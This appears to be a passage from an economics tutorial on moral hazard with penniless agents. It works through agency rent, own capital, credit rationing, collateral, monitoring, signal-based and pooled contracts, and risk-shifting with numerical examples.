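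The agent's position also helps distinguish limited liability from risk aversion. Under limited liability, the agent is strictly better off with the job than without it, and pay after failure is as low as it can go. When the problem is risk aversion, the agent is only just willing to sign. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) finds the same pattern in a more elaborate setting, where the principal applies a statistical test to how a system moves over time. With unlimited penalties, both the incentive and participation conditions hold with equality. When the principal can't fine the agent, only the incentive condition does, and the lower payment is zero.

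Insurance would help a risk-averse agent but would not reduce the rent. The rent falls if the agent can put up some money or the principal can get better evidence. In the running example, the principal has a surplus of 2 if p_L, the probability of success under shirking, is 0.4, but a loss of 4 if it is 0.5. Few principals know that probability so precisely, so the designer should be wary of rough estimates.

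The agent may have chosen those odds. Garrett and colleagues study an agent who designs the project before the principal offers a contract, much as an entrepreneur writes a business plan before meeting investors. Output can be anything from 0 to 1. The agent could make the maximum output free to produce, but would then earn no rent, because the principal could get it without paying. The agent does best with a project that either succeeds or fails, since having only two outcomes reveals less about effort. The project succeeds about 37 percent of the time with no effort, and the agent makes further effort as costly as possible while keeping the principal willing to pay for certain success. Each side ends up with about 0.37, and the remaining 0.26 goes on needless costs.

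An agent who could set the private benefit B in the running example would face a similar choice. The agent would earn no rent if B were 0, and the principal would not invest if it were 9. The agent would choose B = 7.5, which gives the agent the entire gain of 20 and leaves the principal just willing to invest.

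## How much of the agent's own money is needed, and how large the project can be

The project costs 60 and the pledgeable income is 56, so an agent with no money leaves the principal 4 short. The project goes ahead if the agent can put in that 4.

Suppose the agent contributes a stake A and the principal pays the other 60 − A. The agent still receives 30 after success and nothing after failure, so the incentive to work is the same as before. On average,

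principal's gain = 56 − (60 − A) = A − 4,

agent's gain = 24 − A.

| Stake A | Project goes ahead? | Principal's gain | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 4 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | yes | 6 | 14 |
| 24 or more | yes | 20 | 0 |

With wealth of 24, the agent pays for the whole rent in advance. Net of the stake, he gains 6 after success and loses 24 after failure, the same payoffs as under the penalty contract. Wealth beyond 24 makes no difference, because the agent would refuse to pay more for the job than it is worth to him.

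In general, the project goes ahead if

A ≥ I − p_H·(R − B/Δp),

and the principal can keep the whole gain if

A ≥ p_H·B/Δp.

The two thresholds differ by the joint gain, p_H·R − I. If a success returned 105 instead of 100, the first threshold would fall from 4 to zero, but the agent would still need to put in 24 for the principal to keep the entire joint gain.

In the cost-of-effort form, the first threshold is the same and the second is lower, at p_L·B/Δp = 15. Di Tillio works through a similar case in *Moral Hazard in the Credit Market*, also with a cost of 60 and a return of 100. Effort costs the entrepreneur 10 and raises the chance of success from 50 to 75 percent. The smallest bonus that induces effort is 40, so the entrepreneur can promise the bank at most 60 after success, or 45 on average. He therefore needs 15 of his own money, three times the project's net value of 5.

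The principal also has to know how much money the agent has. An agent with 24 who can convincingly claim to have only 4 gets the whole gain of 20 instead of none of it.

### Why a higher interest rate doesn't help

Holmstrom and Tirole apply the first threshold to lending, with the agent as borrower and the principal as lender. The lender will advance no more than the pledgeable income, which is 56 here. A borrower who needs more can't get it by offering a higher interest rate, a situation economists call credit rationing.

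A borrower with no money who asks for 60 would have to promise to repay 75 after success, an interest rate of 25 percent. He would then keep 25, which is too small a bonus to make him work. Raising the repayment further recovers some of the lender's loss, but even a promise of the entire 100 pays back only 50 on average. The lender does best with a repayment of 70, which brings in 56 on average.

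A borrower with 4 of his own money needs a loan of 56 and can promise to repay 70, which is also 25 percent interest. The two borrowers have the same project and offer the same rate, but only one of them gets a loan.

Kjenstad and Su contrast credit with goods such as apples, where a buyer can get as many as she wants at the market price. They distinguish two kinds of credit rationing: borrowers may get a smaller loan than they want at the going rate, or they may be unable to get the loan they need at any rate. A project of fixed size leads to the second kind. If the borrower can scale the project down, he gets a smaller loan instead.

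### When lenders compete

When lenders compete, the threshold is still 4, but lenders only break even, so a borrower who meets the threshold gets the project's full net value of 20. As Spiegel puts it, the borrower captures either all of this value or none of it. Having 4 of his own money therefore gains him 20. Any wealth beyond that adds nothing to his gain, and he has no reason to hide his money.

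Further wealth does make the loan safer. With a stake of 10, the borrower needs only 50 and owes 62.50 after success. He keeps 37.50, so he will work even if the private benefit is as high as 0.3 × 37.50 = 11.25. With a stake of exactly 4, he keeps 30, which leaves no margin. If the private benefit were 9.50 instead of 9, he would shirk, and the lender would collect 35 on average on a loan of 56. A lender who isn't sure of B should therefore ask for more than the minimum stake.

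A larger stake strengthens the borrower's incentives only if the lender responds by reducing the debt. When the principal sets the terms, the larger stake pays for the rent and leaves the bonus at 30. This qualifies the common idea that borrowers work harder when they have "skin in the game".

The agent's existing debts also reduce the stake he can offer. Spiegel adds an earlier secured debt to the model and shows that it makes investment less likely. A borrower with 10 in cash and a secured debt of 8 has only 2 to offer, so he can't fund a project that someone with 4 in cash and no debts could.

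### How large the project can be

Now let the parties choose the size of the project, with the return and the private benefit both proportional to it. Each unit invested returns 100/60 after success and offers a private benefit of 9/60 = 0.15. The agent then needs a bonus of 0.15/0.3 = 0.50 per unit, and the pledgeable income per unit is

ρ = 0.8 × (100/60 − 0.50) = 56/60.

Lenders put in I − A and can collect ρ·I at most, so

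I ≤ A/(1 − ρ) = 15A.

Each unit of stake supports 15 units of investment, 14 of them borrowed. A stake of 4 still supports a project of 60, and a stake of 2, which previously supported nothing, now supports a project of 30.

Every unit invested adds a third to the joint gain, so a borrower who faces competing lenders invests as much as they allow. One more unit of his own money lets him invest 15 more and gain 5, so it is worth 6 to him. Reiter (2020), in *Simple Model of Financial Frictions*, derives a general formula for this figure, which he calls the shadow value of equity:

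(p_H·b/Δp) / (p_H·b/Δp − (p_H·r − 1)) = 0.4/(0.4 − 0.333) = 6,

where b and r are the private benefit and the return per unit.

Under constant returns, no stake is large enough to reach the first best. Every unit of investment is worth the same, so parties who could observe everything would want to expand without limit, but the hidden action limits the project to 15 times the stake. The formula holds only when ρ is below 1. Otherwise, each unit could repay its own cost without weakening the agent's incentives, so lenders would finance a project of any size and the stake wouldn't matter.

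The multiplier of 15 is high because ρ is so close to 1, and it is sensitive to the return. If the return fell by 5 percent, ρ would drop to 52/60 and the multiplier to 7.5. Holmstrom and Tirole cite anecdotal reports from Scandinavia that a dollar of collateral brought in about $1.50 of loans at the height of the 1980s boom and about 70 cents after the crash. These rough figures are far below the $14 of loans per dollar of the agent's own money that a multiplier of 15 implies.

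The limit of 15 times the agent's own money also depends on competition among lenders. If a single principal makes the only offer, each unit of size beyond the point where the agent's stake covers the rent adds 1/3 to the joint gain but 0.4 to the agent's rent, so the principal loses on it. The principal therefore stops at that point, where 0.4 × I = A, or I = 2.5A. For an agent with 4, the principal chooses a project of 10 and keeps 3.33, whereas competing lenders would finance 60. Bargaining power therefore affects the size of the gain as well as its division, unlike in the fixed-size case.

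### When returns diminish

Most projects eventually run out of good uses for money. Suppose that the first 60 units return 100 after success, as before, that the next 60 return only 1.30 each, and that anything beyond 120 isn't worth its cost. The second 60 are still worth investing, since 0.8 × 1.30 = 1.04, so the first best is now a project of 120.

The agent needs the same bonus of 0.50 on every unit, so each unit in the second half has a pledgeable income of 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64 and requires 0.36 of the agent's own money. The whole project needs

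4 + 60 × 0.36 = 25.6.

An agent with 25.6 or more of their own money reaches the first best if lenders compete. An agent with 10 gets a project of about 77, and one with 4 gets a project of 60. The last units are the hardest to finance because they are barely worth doing, yet the agent is as tempted to misbehave on them as on any others.

Holmstrom and Tirole find this pattern in a general version with smoothly diminishing returns. Firms with enough assets all invest the same efficient amount, and the others invest less. Richer firms also finance a larger share of their investment themselves. In the example, the share rises from about 7 percent (4/60) to about 21 percent (25.6/120). Bacchetta and Caminal (2000) use the same division in a model of the credit market, where hidden actions matter only when a firm's internal funds and collateral are small enough. "Affluent" firms can therefore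 borrow freely, while poor ones can't.

Whether hidden effort prevents first-best investment therefore depends partly on how quickly returns diminish. A restaurant owner who wants one restaurant may need only modest savings, while a founder whose business can keep growing at the same return will always want more money than lenders will provide.

### Collateral that is worth less to the lender

An agent with no cash may still own a house or a van. If the lender values that asset as highly as the agent does, it works like cash, but the lender usually values it less. Tirole lists seven reasons, including the legal cost of seizing and selling assets, the owner's attachment to a family home, and skills that make a machine more productive in its owner's hands. Slow courts further reduce an asset's value to the lender. Tirole cites research on Italy showing that credit is harder to get in provinces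 with long trials.

Suppose the agent pledges something worth C to himself and βC to the lender, who takes it only if the project fails. The threat of losing it does part of the work of the bonus, so the agent's cash reward after success can fall from 30 to 30 − C. The lender gains C in cash after success and βC in seized property after failure. The smallest pledge that makes up for a shortage of cash is

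C = (I − A − p_H·(R − B/Δp)) / (p_H + (1 − p_H)·β).

With A = 0 and β = 0.5, the property is worth 4/0.9 = 4.44. The agent loses it one time in five, and half its value disappears each time, so the expected waste is 0.44. The joint gain falls only slightly, from 20 to 19.56, and the project can start.

The pledge works even if the property is worthless to the lender (β = 0), because the agent still stands to lose it. The agent pledges 5 and keeps 25 after success. The lender collects 0.8 × 75 = 60 on average, and the expected waste is 1.

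The lender should take the property only after failure. If the lender took it regardless of the outcome, it would add nothing to the agent's incentives, and at β = 0.5 he would have to give up 8 to cover the shortage of 4. The waste would then be 4 instead of 0.44.

Because pledging is wasteful, an agent with cash uses the cash first, and the borrowers with the least money pledge the most. Tirole notes that this prediction reverses when borrowers have private information about project quality, since strong borrowers then pledge collateral to set themselves apart. In a version of his model where project size can vary, borrowers with a milder incentive problem borrow more and pledge less. He finds some support for this in 1991 work by Boot and colleagues, who found lower collateral requirements on larger loans. That finding doesn't test the account directly, because loan records don't show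 the incentive problem.

Pledging can also create a new hidden action, because a borrower who expects the project to fail has little reason to maintain a machine that the lender will then take.

Holmstrom and Tirole consider the role of own capital the most important caveat to their model, because that role makes sense mainly for entrepreneurs, while professional managers run most firms with other people's money. They favor the interpretation that managers enjoy continuing benefits in proportion to the funds they control, so losing those funds hurts them much as losing their own would. Tirole similarly treats a manager's job as a form of collateral. Dismissal after poor results hurts the manager more than it benefits investors, who may have to pay the replacement a rent too. So a manager with no savings may still have something to lose, if the board really would dismiss him.

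### Who loses funding when capital is scarce

Small changes in conditions can greatly change the minimum stake. If investors required a return of 5 percent instead of zero, they would advance only 56/1.05 = 53.33, and the minimum stake would rise from 4 to 6.67. The project would still be worth 80 − 63 = 17. If the return after success fell to 95 in a recession, the minimum stake would double to 8. In both cases the agents with the least money would lose funding, although their projects are as good as anyone else's.

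Holmstrom and Tirole prove a version of this for a whole economy, in which poorer firms can also borrow from banks that monitor them. If banks lose capital, firms' own assets shrink, or savers supply less, then total investment falls, the minimum stake rises, and the firms with the least capital lose their funding first. Suppose instead that the minimum stake fell. More firms would then invest, and savers would provide the extra money only at a higher interest rate. Funds from both savers and banks would become more expensive, which would raise the minimum stake, contradicting the assumption.

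Falling asset prices can raise the minimum stake the agent needs. In another of Tirole's models, a project may turn out to be hopeless after the investment, and the lender then recovers only the sale price of the equipment. Suppose this happens one time in ten. If the equipment sells for 40, the minimum stake in the running example is 60 − 0.9 × 56 − 0.1 × 40 = 5.6. If many firms sell similar equipment at once and the price halves, the minimum stake rises to 7.6. Tirole uses the same reasoning to explain why a gas pipeline company can borrow more easily than a Silicon Valley firm, whose assets are harder to put to another use.

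The evidence that Holmstrom and Tirole cite fits their prediction. Small firms cut inventories and production most when money is tight, and changes in bank lending across US states in 1990–91 followed how well capitalized each state's banks had been in 1989. But they acknowledge a simpler explanation for the small firms' cuts, that assessing a borrower has a fixed cost which a small loan may not justify. In *The Credit Crunch*, his 2026 MIT lecture slides, Caballero still recommends the model for organizing thoughts about a crisis, and gives the failure of Silicon Valley Bank and its effect on small businesses as an example.

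The prediction about who drops out first relies on a fixed project size. Under constant returns, all firms follow the same plan in proportion to their assets, so a squeeze shrinks them all by the same percentage and excludes none. With diminishing returns, a loss of bank capital could hurt either larger or smaller firms more. Larger firms borrow less relative to their assets, which protects them, but their last units of investment are less profitable, so a rise in the cost of funds makes them cut back more.

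## Lowering the rent with monitoring, better evidence and several projects

If the agent has no money and nobody else provides the missing 4, the principal needs a way to get good work for less than 24 on average. A monitor can make shirking less attractive. Extra evidence can make good work easier to recognize, and so can a second project run by the same agent, though this is less obvious. Harris and Raviv's result implies that none of this would be worth paying for if the agent were rich.

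### Monitoring, and the monitor's own incentives

Suppose a monitor can halve the private benefit to 4.5 at a cost of c. The bonus drops to 4.5/0.3 = 15 and the agent's average pay to 12. The principal's gain is then

80 − 12 − 60 − c = 8 − c,

so the project goes ahead if c is below 8.

Monitoring leaves some temptation because a monitor can't see everything. *Supplement to Holström and Tirole (1997)* (Bizzotto, 2016) gives the example of an entrepreneur who diverts company money to buy a car. He benefits a lot, but a bank that monitors him will find the car. An entrepreneur who spends the day at his desk checking share prices benefits less but is much harder to catch.

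Monitoring is also a hidden action. A principal who funds the whole project has a good reason to monitor, because without monitoring a bonus of 15 is too small to stop the agent from shirking. Monitoring therefore raises the chance of success by 0.3, and since the principal keeps 85 after success, it is worth 25.50 to them. But if a thousand small investors fund the project, none of them will spend c on monitoring to protect a thousandth of the return. They have to hire a monitor, who will do the job only for a bonus of at least c/Δp after success.

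The monitor's average pay is then p_H·c/Δp = (8/3)·c, which covers the monitoring cost c and leaves a rent of (5/3)·c. If the monitor has no money either, the investors' gain falls to 8 − (8/3)·c, and the project goes ahead only if c is below 3.

A monitor with money can pay for this rent in advance by investing

p_L·c/Δp = (5/3)·c

in the project. At c = 6, a bank puts in 10 and other investors put in 50. After success the agent gets 15, the bank 20 and the investors 65. The bank receives 16 on average, which covers its investment of 10 and its monitoring cost of 6. The investors receive 52 on average and so gain 2, as if they could monitor the agent themselves at a cost of 6.

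This is why the banks in Holmstrom and Tirole's model need capital of their own, and why a shortage of it matters. If banks could earn 25 percent elsewhere, this bank would put in only 8 for the same claim. The investors would then have to put in 52, exactly what they get back. At any higher rate, the project would not be funded.

Monitoring uses real resources, so agents who can borrow without it do. At c = 10, for example, an agent with 4 or more borrows directly, one with between 2 and 4 needs a bank as well as other investors, and one with less than 2 gets no funding.

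### Paying for the best evidence

Now suppose there is no monitor, but the principal can see a signal besides success or failure, such as an engineer's report on the work. The signal is favourable with probability 0.9 after the good action and 0.4 after the bad one. Given the action, it is independent of whether the project succeeds. There are now four possible results:

| Result | Probability, good action | Probability, bad action | Ratio |
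|---|---|---|---|
| Success, favourable signal | 0.72 | 0.20 | 3.6 |
| Success, unfavourable signal | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Failure, favourable signal | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| Failure, unfavourable signal | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio, which shows how much more probable a result is after good work than after bad. Laffont and Martimort's rule for several outcomes also applies here, so the principal should pay only for the result with the highest ratio. The bonus becomes 9/(0.72 − 0.20) = 17.3, and the agent collects it 72 percent of the time, for an average of 12.5. The principal gains 7.5 instead of losing 4.

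If the agent earns the bonus with probability q_H after the good action and q_L after the bad one, average pay is

B / (1 − q_L/q_H).

Success alone has a ratio of 1.6, which gives 24, while a favourable signal alone has a ratio of 2.25, which gives 16.2. Because success is weaker evidence of effort than a favourable signal, the principal could fund the project by paying for a favourable signal and ignoring whether the project succeeds, even though success is all the principal cares about.

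Even perfect evidence cannot push average pay below B, which is 9 here, because an agent who is caught still keeps the private benefit.

### The contract as a statistical test

The same formula describes a statistical test. The principal tests whether the agent shirked and pays the bonus if the evidence against shirking is strong enough. Then q_L is the false positive rate, the share of shirkers who collect the bonus, and q_H is the true positive rate. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, prove that the contract with the lowest average pay corresponds to the test with the lowest ratio of false to true positives. Their result also covers agents with more than two actions, where the test must work against the alternative that is hardest to rule out.

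Saig and his co-authors applied this to companies that sell text from language models. Customers usually pay by the amount of text and can't see which model produced it, so the seller can save money by running a cheaper one. For computer code, a customer could instead pay only if the code passes a set of tests. They calculated the necessary payments for CodeLlama, an older family of open models, using published pass rates on two sets of programming problems. The easier set needed the higher payment because the smaller models did nearly as well on it as the largest one, so a pass was weaker evidence of which model had run.

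### Which signals are worth having

Holmstrom showed that an extra signal improves on a contract based on the payoff alone roughly when it reveals something about the agent's action that the payoff doesn't. The resulting principle is that a contract should use every signal that is informative about effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) describes this principle as widely believed to be the most robust result in the field. Holmstrom's proof checks only whether the agent would gain from a small change in effort. The 2018 paper extends the condition to large changes, and with two actions there is only one change to check.

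The principle is too strong when the agent is risk-neutral and penniless. Suppose two farmers have the same weather. In half of all years the crop succeeds even without effort, in a fifth it fails regardless, and in the rest it succeeds only with effort. If one farmer is known to work hard, a neighbour whose crop fails in a year when the hard worker's succeeds must have shirked. A landlord could threaten a risk-averse neighbour who has savings with a large fine only in that case. A diligent farmer would never pay it, so the comparison restores the first best.

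A penniless farmer already gets nothing after a failure, so proof that he caused it doesn't help the landlord. The landlord needs to know whether a success came from effort or luck, and the neighbour's crop doesn't show that, so average pay stays at 24. With limited liability, a signal is therefore valuable only if it raises the highest likelihood ratio.

Evidence also costs money. As *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) points out, the informativeness principle shows that precision has a benefit, but a principal deciding whether to pay for it has to know how large the benefit is. In the running example, the signal is worth up to 7.5, because the project would not go ahead without it. The principal can also wait and commission the engineer's report only after a success, since a failed project earns no bonus. The project succeeds four times in five, so each report can cost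 up to 9.4.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts of this kind, in which the principal sees a cheap signal and then decides whether to buy a better one. In one of its examples, work costs the agent 1 and earns the principal 2, but only an inspection costing 1 can show whether the agent did the work. The work creates a surplus of 1, but the principal keeps none of it because paying for both the work and the inspection uses up the entire return.

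If the principal commissioned a report after a random one in ten successes and paid 173 when it was favourable, the agent's average pay would be the same and the cost of reports would fall by 90 percent. But 173 is more than the project returns, and an agent with even a slight dislike of risk would want extra pay to accept the gamble. In theory the principal can always save a little more by inspecting less often and paying more for a favourable report, so there is no best contract. One realistic restriction is that an inspection may only lower the agent's pay. Inspecting half of the successes then brings average pay down to 16.7, compared with 12.5 when the principal inspects them all.

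The principal can sometimes get better evidence by waiting. In *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, a longer record gives a more accurate test but delays the reward, which matters because the paper assumes the agent is more impatient than the principal. In one simulation, a health insurer wants a customer to walk more but sees only weekly weight measurements. The cheapest contract uses 80 weeks of measurements and pays about $217 if they pass the test. A shorter record would be noisier, so the reward would have to be larger.

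### Two projects under one agent

Suppose the agent runs two projects of the same kind, and luck in one is independent of luck in the other. If the principal pays a separate bonus of 30 for each success, on average the agent earns 48 and the principal loses 8. The principal does better by paying a single prize W only when both projects succeed.

The agent wins the prize with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 after working on both projects, 0.40 after working on one and 0.25 after working on neither. There are two ways to deviate, and the prize has to deter each of them:

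shirking on both: (0.64 − 0.25)·W ≥ 18, so W ≥ 46.2,

shirking on one: (0.64 − 0.40)·W ≥ 9, so W ≥ 37.5.

A prize of 46.2 deters the agent from shirking on either one project or both. Shirking on both is more tempting, because an agent who neglects one project will probably miss the prize anyway and so has less reason to take care of the other. Average pay is 0.64 × 46.2 = 29.5, or 14.8 per project. The principal gains 10.5 on the two projects together, so it funds both.

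Tirole, who credits the argument to Douglas Diamond, calls this cross-pledging. An agent with no money still can't lose anything he owns, but he can lose what he would have earned on the other project. The benefit grows with the number of projects:

| Projects | Prize if all succeed | Chance of winning it | Average pay per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.80 | 24 |
| 2 | 46.2 | 0.64 | 14.8 |
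| 3 | 69.8 | 0.51 | 11.9 |
| 5 | 152 | 0.33 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 846 | 0.11 | 9.1 |

With eleven or more projects, the prize would exceed the most they can return. Tirole shows that ordinary debt works instead when the number of projects is very large. An agent who owes 60 per project and works on all of them keeps 20 per project, because luck averages out across projects. If he shirks on all of them, he defaults and gets only the private benefit of 9.

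The gain disappears if the projects always succeed or fail together. The agent then wins the prize with probability 0.8 after working on both and 0.5 after working on neither, so the prize has to be 18/0.3 = 60, which brings average pay back to 24 per project. Cross-pledging withholds the reward for a successful project when the other fails, but with perfect correlation this never happens if the agent works on both projects or on neither.

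Linking projects run by two different people also doesn't help by itself. Each person controls only one project, so a joint prize makes his pay depend on his partner's luck as well as his own, and average pay stays at 24. Yet lenders such as the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh make small borrowers answer for each other's loans. Tirole offers two explanations. The first is that borrowers may care about each other. If each values the other's income at a fifth of his own, average pay falls to 24/1.2 = 20, which is just low enough. The second is that borrowers may watch each other more cheaply than a bank could. If each can halve the other's private benefit at a cost of 4.5 to himself, a joint prize of 23.1 each makes them both watch and work. The lender then pays 14.8 per project, the same as it would pay one person running both.

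### Projects in sequence

So far the agent has chosen both actions before seeing either result. If the projects instead run one after the other, an agent whose first project fails can no longer win the prize, so he shirks on the second.

Knowing this, he also has less reason to work on the first project, because failure would leave him with an easy second job and a private benefit of 9. To make working on the first project worthwhile, the expected prize after a first success must exceed that benefit by 30, so 0.8·W = 39 and the prize rises to 48.8. If the principal has promised to fund both projects whatever happens, the gain on the pair drops from 10.5 to 2.8.

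It is better to cancel the second project after a failure. Failure then leaves the agent with nothing, so 0.8·W need only be 30 and the prize falls to 37.5. The agent's average pay is 24 for the whole sequence, the same as for a single project. The second project starts four times in five, and the principal's gain is

20 + 0.8 × 20 − 24 = 12.

This is more than the principal gets from running the projects side by side, although the joint gain is 36 instead of 40. One time in five, the first project fails and the principal cancels the second, even though it is a good project. The two are independent, so the first failure is no evidence about the second project's prospects, but Tirole notes that the threat to cancel can still be worth making.

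The principal's threat to stop funding is credible, since funding a penniless agent again would lose money. The promise to continue after a first success is less credible, because continuing costs 60 and returns only 0.8 × 62.5 = 50 net of the prize, so the principal would rather stop. An agent who suspects this won't work for a deferred prize. The principal can instead pay 30 right after the first success and have the agent invest 24 of it in the second project. Average payoffs are the same, but the principal now gains 20 by continuing. In Tirole's version, where lenders compete and projects can vary in size, a series of short loans like this does as well as any long-term contract, and a successful borrower gets a larger second project.

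A similar problem arises when the client can leave after any result, as in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026). If the client pays only for an unbroken run of successes and leaves at the first failure, the provider never gets paid and has no reason to do good work. If the client instead pays for each success and leaves after the first, the provider receives exactly one payment whichever quality of service it chose, so the cheaper one may be more profitable. The paper's solution is to pay a fixed sum whenever the record so far is at least as likely under good service as under bad.

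### What each repair requires and how it fails

| Repair | Agent's average pay | Principal's gain | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 12 | 8 − c | A monitor with (5/3)·c to invest | The monitor and the agent collude |
| Extra signal | 12.5 | 7.5, less the cost of the signal | A verifiable signal with known error rates | The signal is less reliable than expected, or the agent forges it |
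| Two projects at once | 14.8 each | 5.2 each | Independent projects that one agent can handle | The agent makes the results move together |
| Two projects in sequence | 24 in all | 12 in all | A believable promise of a second project | The principal stops after a success |

Collusion can wipe out the saving from monitoring. At c = 3, the monitor's bonus is 10 and the agent's is 15. Doing their jobs raises their combined expected pay by 0.3 × 25 = 7.50, but slacking off saves them 3 and brings a private benefit of 9, so they are better off agreeing to slack and sharing the proceeds. The agent has no cash for a bribe, but he can promise part of his bonus or return the favour later. To deter a pair who share everything, the principal must offer them a combined bonus of 30, which is what the agent alone needed without a monitor. Borrowers who are supposed to watch each other may not even need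 an agreement, since they can, as Tirole notes, settle into a habit of not watching.

When the contract uses an extra signal, the main danger is a small mistake about how accurate the signal is. The bonus of 17.3 is only just enough if bad work gets a favourable report 40 percent of the time. If the true figure is 50 percent, the agent shirks and the principal loses 14.3. A bonus of 20 costs 1.9 more on average but keeps the agent working as long as the figure is no higher than 54 percent, so the larger bonus is probably worth paying unless the error rates are very well established.

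The agent may also work on the signal instead of the project. If he can guarantee himself a favourable report for less than 5.2, he will shirk and do that. This is one reason to be careful about ignoring success and paying for reports alone, as suggested earlier. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes moving in this direction himself, from narrow models of pay for performance to broader ones in which employees have several tasks and firms rely on much besides money to motivate them.

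Pooling also gives the agent a reason to choose correlated projects. If he is promised 46.2 for two successes, he wins the prize more often when the projects succeed or fail together. Tirole makes this point about an agent who keeps working. In the running example, the prize is too small to prevent shirking when the projects are correlated, so the agent neglects both. He then expects 41.1 instead of 29.5, while the principal loses 43. Investors often can't tell how closely a firm's activities are related, and moving into truly unrelated ones may take the agent outside his expertise. Tirole reports that some observers believe American savings and loan associations became more likely to fail after they branched out from home mortgages in the early 1980s.

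The size of the temptation, B, also limits the choice of method. Tests and pooling can't bring average pay below B, so they can't make a project worth 20 viable when B is above 20 and the agent has no money. Monitoring can, because it reduces B itself, but it may have to be combined with another method. At B = 24, a monitor who halves B still leaves average pay at 32. Adding the engineer's report lowers it to 16.6, and the project goes ahead if the monitor and the report together cost less than 3.4.

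## When the bad project is the riskier one

So far, the agent's reason to choose the bad project has been a private benefit. He may also choose it for the money if it succeeds less often than the good project but pays more when it does. Economists call switching to such a project risk-shifting, or asset substitution. The borrower keeps most of the extra return if the project succeeds, while the lender bears most of the loss if it fails.

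Suppose the good project still returns R_G = 100 with probability 0.8, and the bad one returns R_B = 118 with probability 0.5 and has no private benefit. The bad project then returns 59 on average and costs 60, so it is worth −1. The first best is still to fund the good project and gain 20.

### The debt limit

An agent with no money borrows the 60 and promises to repay D after success. He keeps whatever is left, so he picks the good project if

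p_H·(R_G − D) ≥ p_L·(R_B − D),

which rearranges to

D ≤ (p_H·R_G − p_L·R_B)/Δp = (80 − 59)/0.3 = 70.

A lender who wants the good project can therefore expect to be repaid at most 0.8 × 70 = 56. Funding falls short by 4, the same shortfall as with a private benefit of 9. The shortfalls match because an agent with a fixed debt who switches to the bad project gains an extra 18 half the time, which is worth 9 to him on average.

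The lender needs a repayment of 75 to break even on the good project. At that debt, the agent chooses the good project only if R_B is at most 115. If R_B is higher, the lender's shortfall is (4/3)·(R_B − 115).

| R_B | Net value of bad project | Debt limit | Most the lender can expect from the good project | Shortfall | Outcome with debt finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | −5 | 83.3 | 66.7 | none | good project |
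| 115 | −2.5 | 75 | 60 | none | good project |
| 118 | −1 | 70 | 56 | 4 | no project |
| 130 | 5 | 50 | 40 | 20 | bad project |

The last row differs from the private-benefit model because the bad project's upside is cash, which can repay a lender. Once R_B passes 120, the bad project covers its cost. At R_B = 130, a lender can break even by asking for 120 and letting the agent choose the bad project. The parties then gain 5 instead of 20, which is still better than when R_B is 118 and nobody invests.

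### Why a higher interest rate backfires

The agent repays only after success. An increase of 10 in the debt therefore costs him 8 on average with the good project but only 5 with the bad one. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, prove the general version: if a risk-neutral borrower is indifferent between two projects, a higher interest rate makes him prefer the one more likely to end in bankruptcy. This is the incentive effect of interest rates. (They also describe a selection effect, in which a higher rate changes who applies for loans.)

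In the example, the lender's average receipts fall from 56 to 35 as soon as the debt passes 70. They then rise again because the lender takes a growing share of the bad project's return, but they reach only 59 even at a debt of 118, so the lender can't recover its 60 at any interest rate.

The incentive effect can also keep borrowers from getting loans when lending is profitable. Suppose R_B is 112. The debt limit is then 80, and a lender who asks for 80 collects 64 on average. If there isn't enough money for every borrower, one who has been turned away might offer to repay 90. The lender should refuse, because a borrower who owed 90 would switch to the bad project and repay only 45 on average. So the rate doesn't rise, and some borrowers are refused loans that identical borrowers get.

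Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, look at the same temptation from the owner's side. Their owner promises a safe investment, sells bonds on the strength of that promise, and then makes a riskier one. Suppose a trusting lender advances 60 against a promise of 75:

| | Good project | Bad project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average return | 20 | 21.5 | +1.5 |
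| Lender's average return | 60 | 37.5 | −22.5 |
| Total | 80 | 59 | −21 |

The agent destroys 21 of value to gain 1.50. He can do this because the switch also moves 22.50 away from the lender.

Jensen and Meckling stress that lenders who anticipate this will pay less for the promise, so the owner bears the loss. In the example, a promise of 75 raises only 37.50, and the agent misses out on a project worth 20. He would gladly accept a contract term that ruled out the bad project, even if it were expensive to enforce. Jensen and Meckling doubt that such terms can fully solve the problem, because they would have to cover most of what the firm does. Since managers make decisions all the time, the lenders would almost have to run the firm themselves.

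It is less clear how often firms gamble like this. Jensen and Meckling quote an earlier textbook by Eugene Fama and Merton Miller, which called such conflicts probably unimportant in practice, and reply that only evidence can settle the matter. *Dynamic Moral Hazard and Risk-Shifting Incentives in a Leveraged Firm* notes that some studies find more risk-shifting in firms with more debt, while others find less. Berg and Heider (2024), in *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, report a U-shaped relationship in American and European data, with the least risk-taking at medium levels of debt. In their model, moderately indebted firms avoid risk so they can still issue safe debt later. The agent in the running example has no later borrowing to protect, so the example probably overstates how readily such a firm would gamble.

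### Letting investors share the upside

The debt limit arises because a debt contract gives the agent everything above a fixed sum. If the investors instead take a 75 percent share of the return, the agent gets 0.25 × 80 = 20 from the good project and 0.25 × 59 = 14.75 from the bad one, so he picks the good project. The investors get back 0.75 × 80 = 60, the project goes ahead, and the agent keeps its full value of 20.

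The agent would make the same choice with a share of 1 percent, because a fixed share of a larger average is larger. A principal who makes the only offer could therefore keep almost all of the 20, even though the agent has no money. Unlike a private benefit, risk-shifting on its own doesn't force the principal to leave the agent a rent.

The principal could also pay a small bonus only when the return is exactly 100. The bad project never returns 100, so an agent who chose it would earn nothing. A bonus of 1 costs 0.80 on average and leaves the principal with 19.20. If the principal collects the rest of the return, even a flat bonus of 1 for any success would work here, because the good project succeeds more often.

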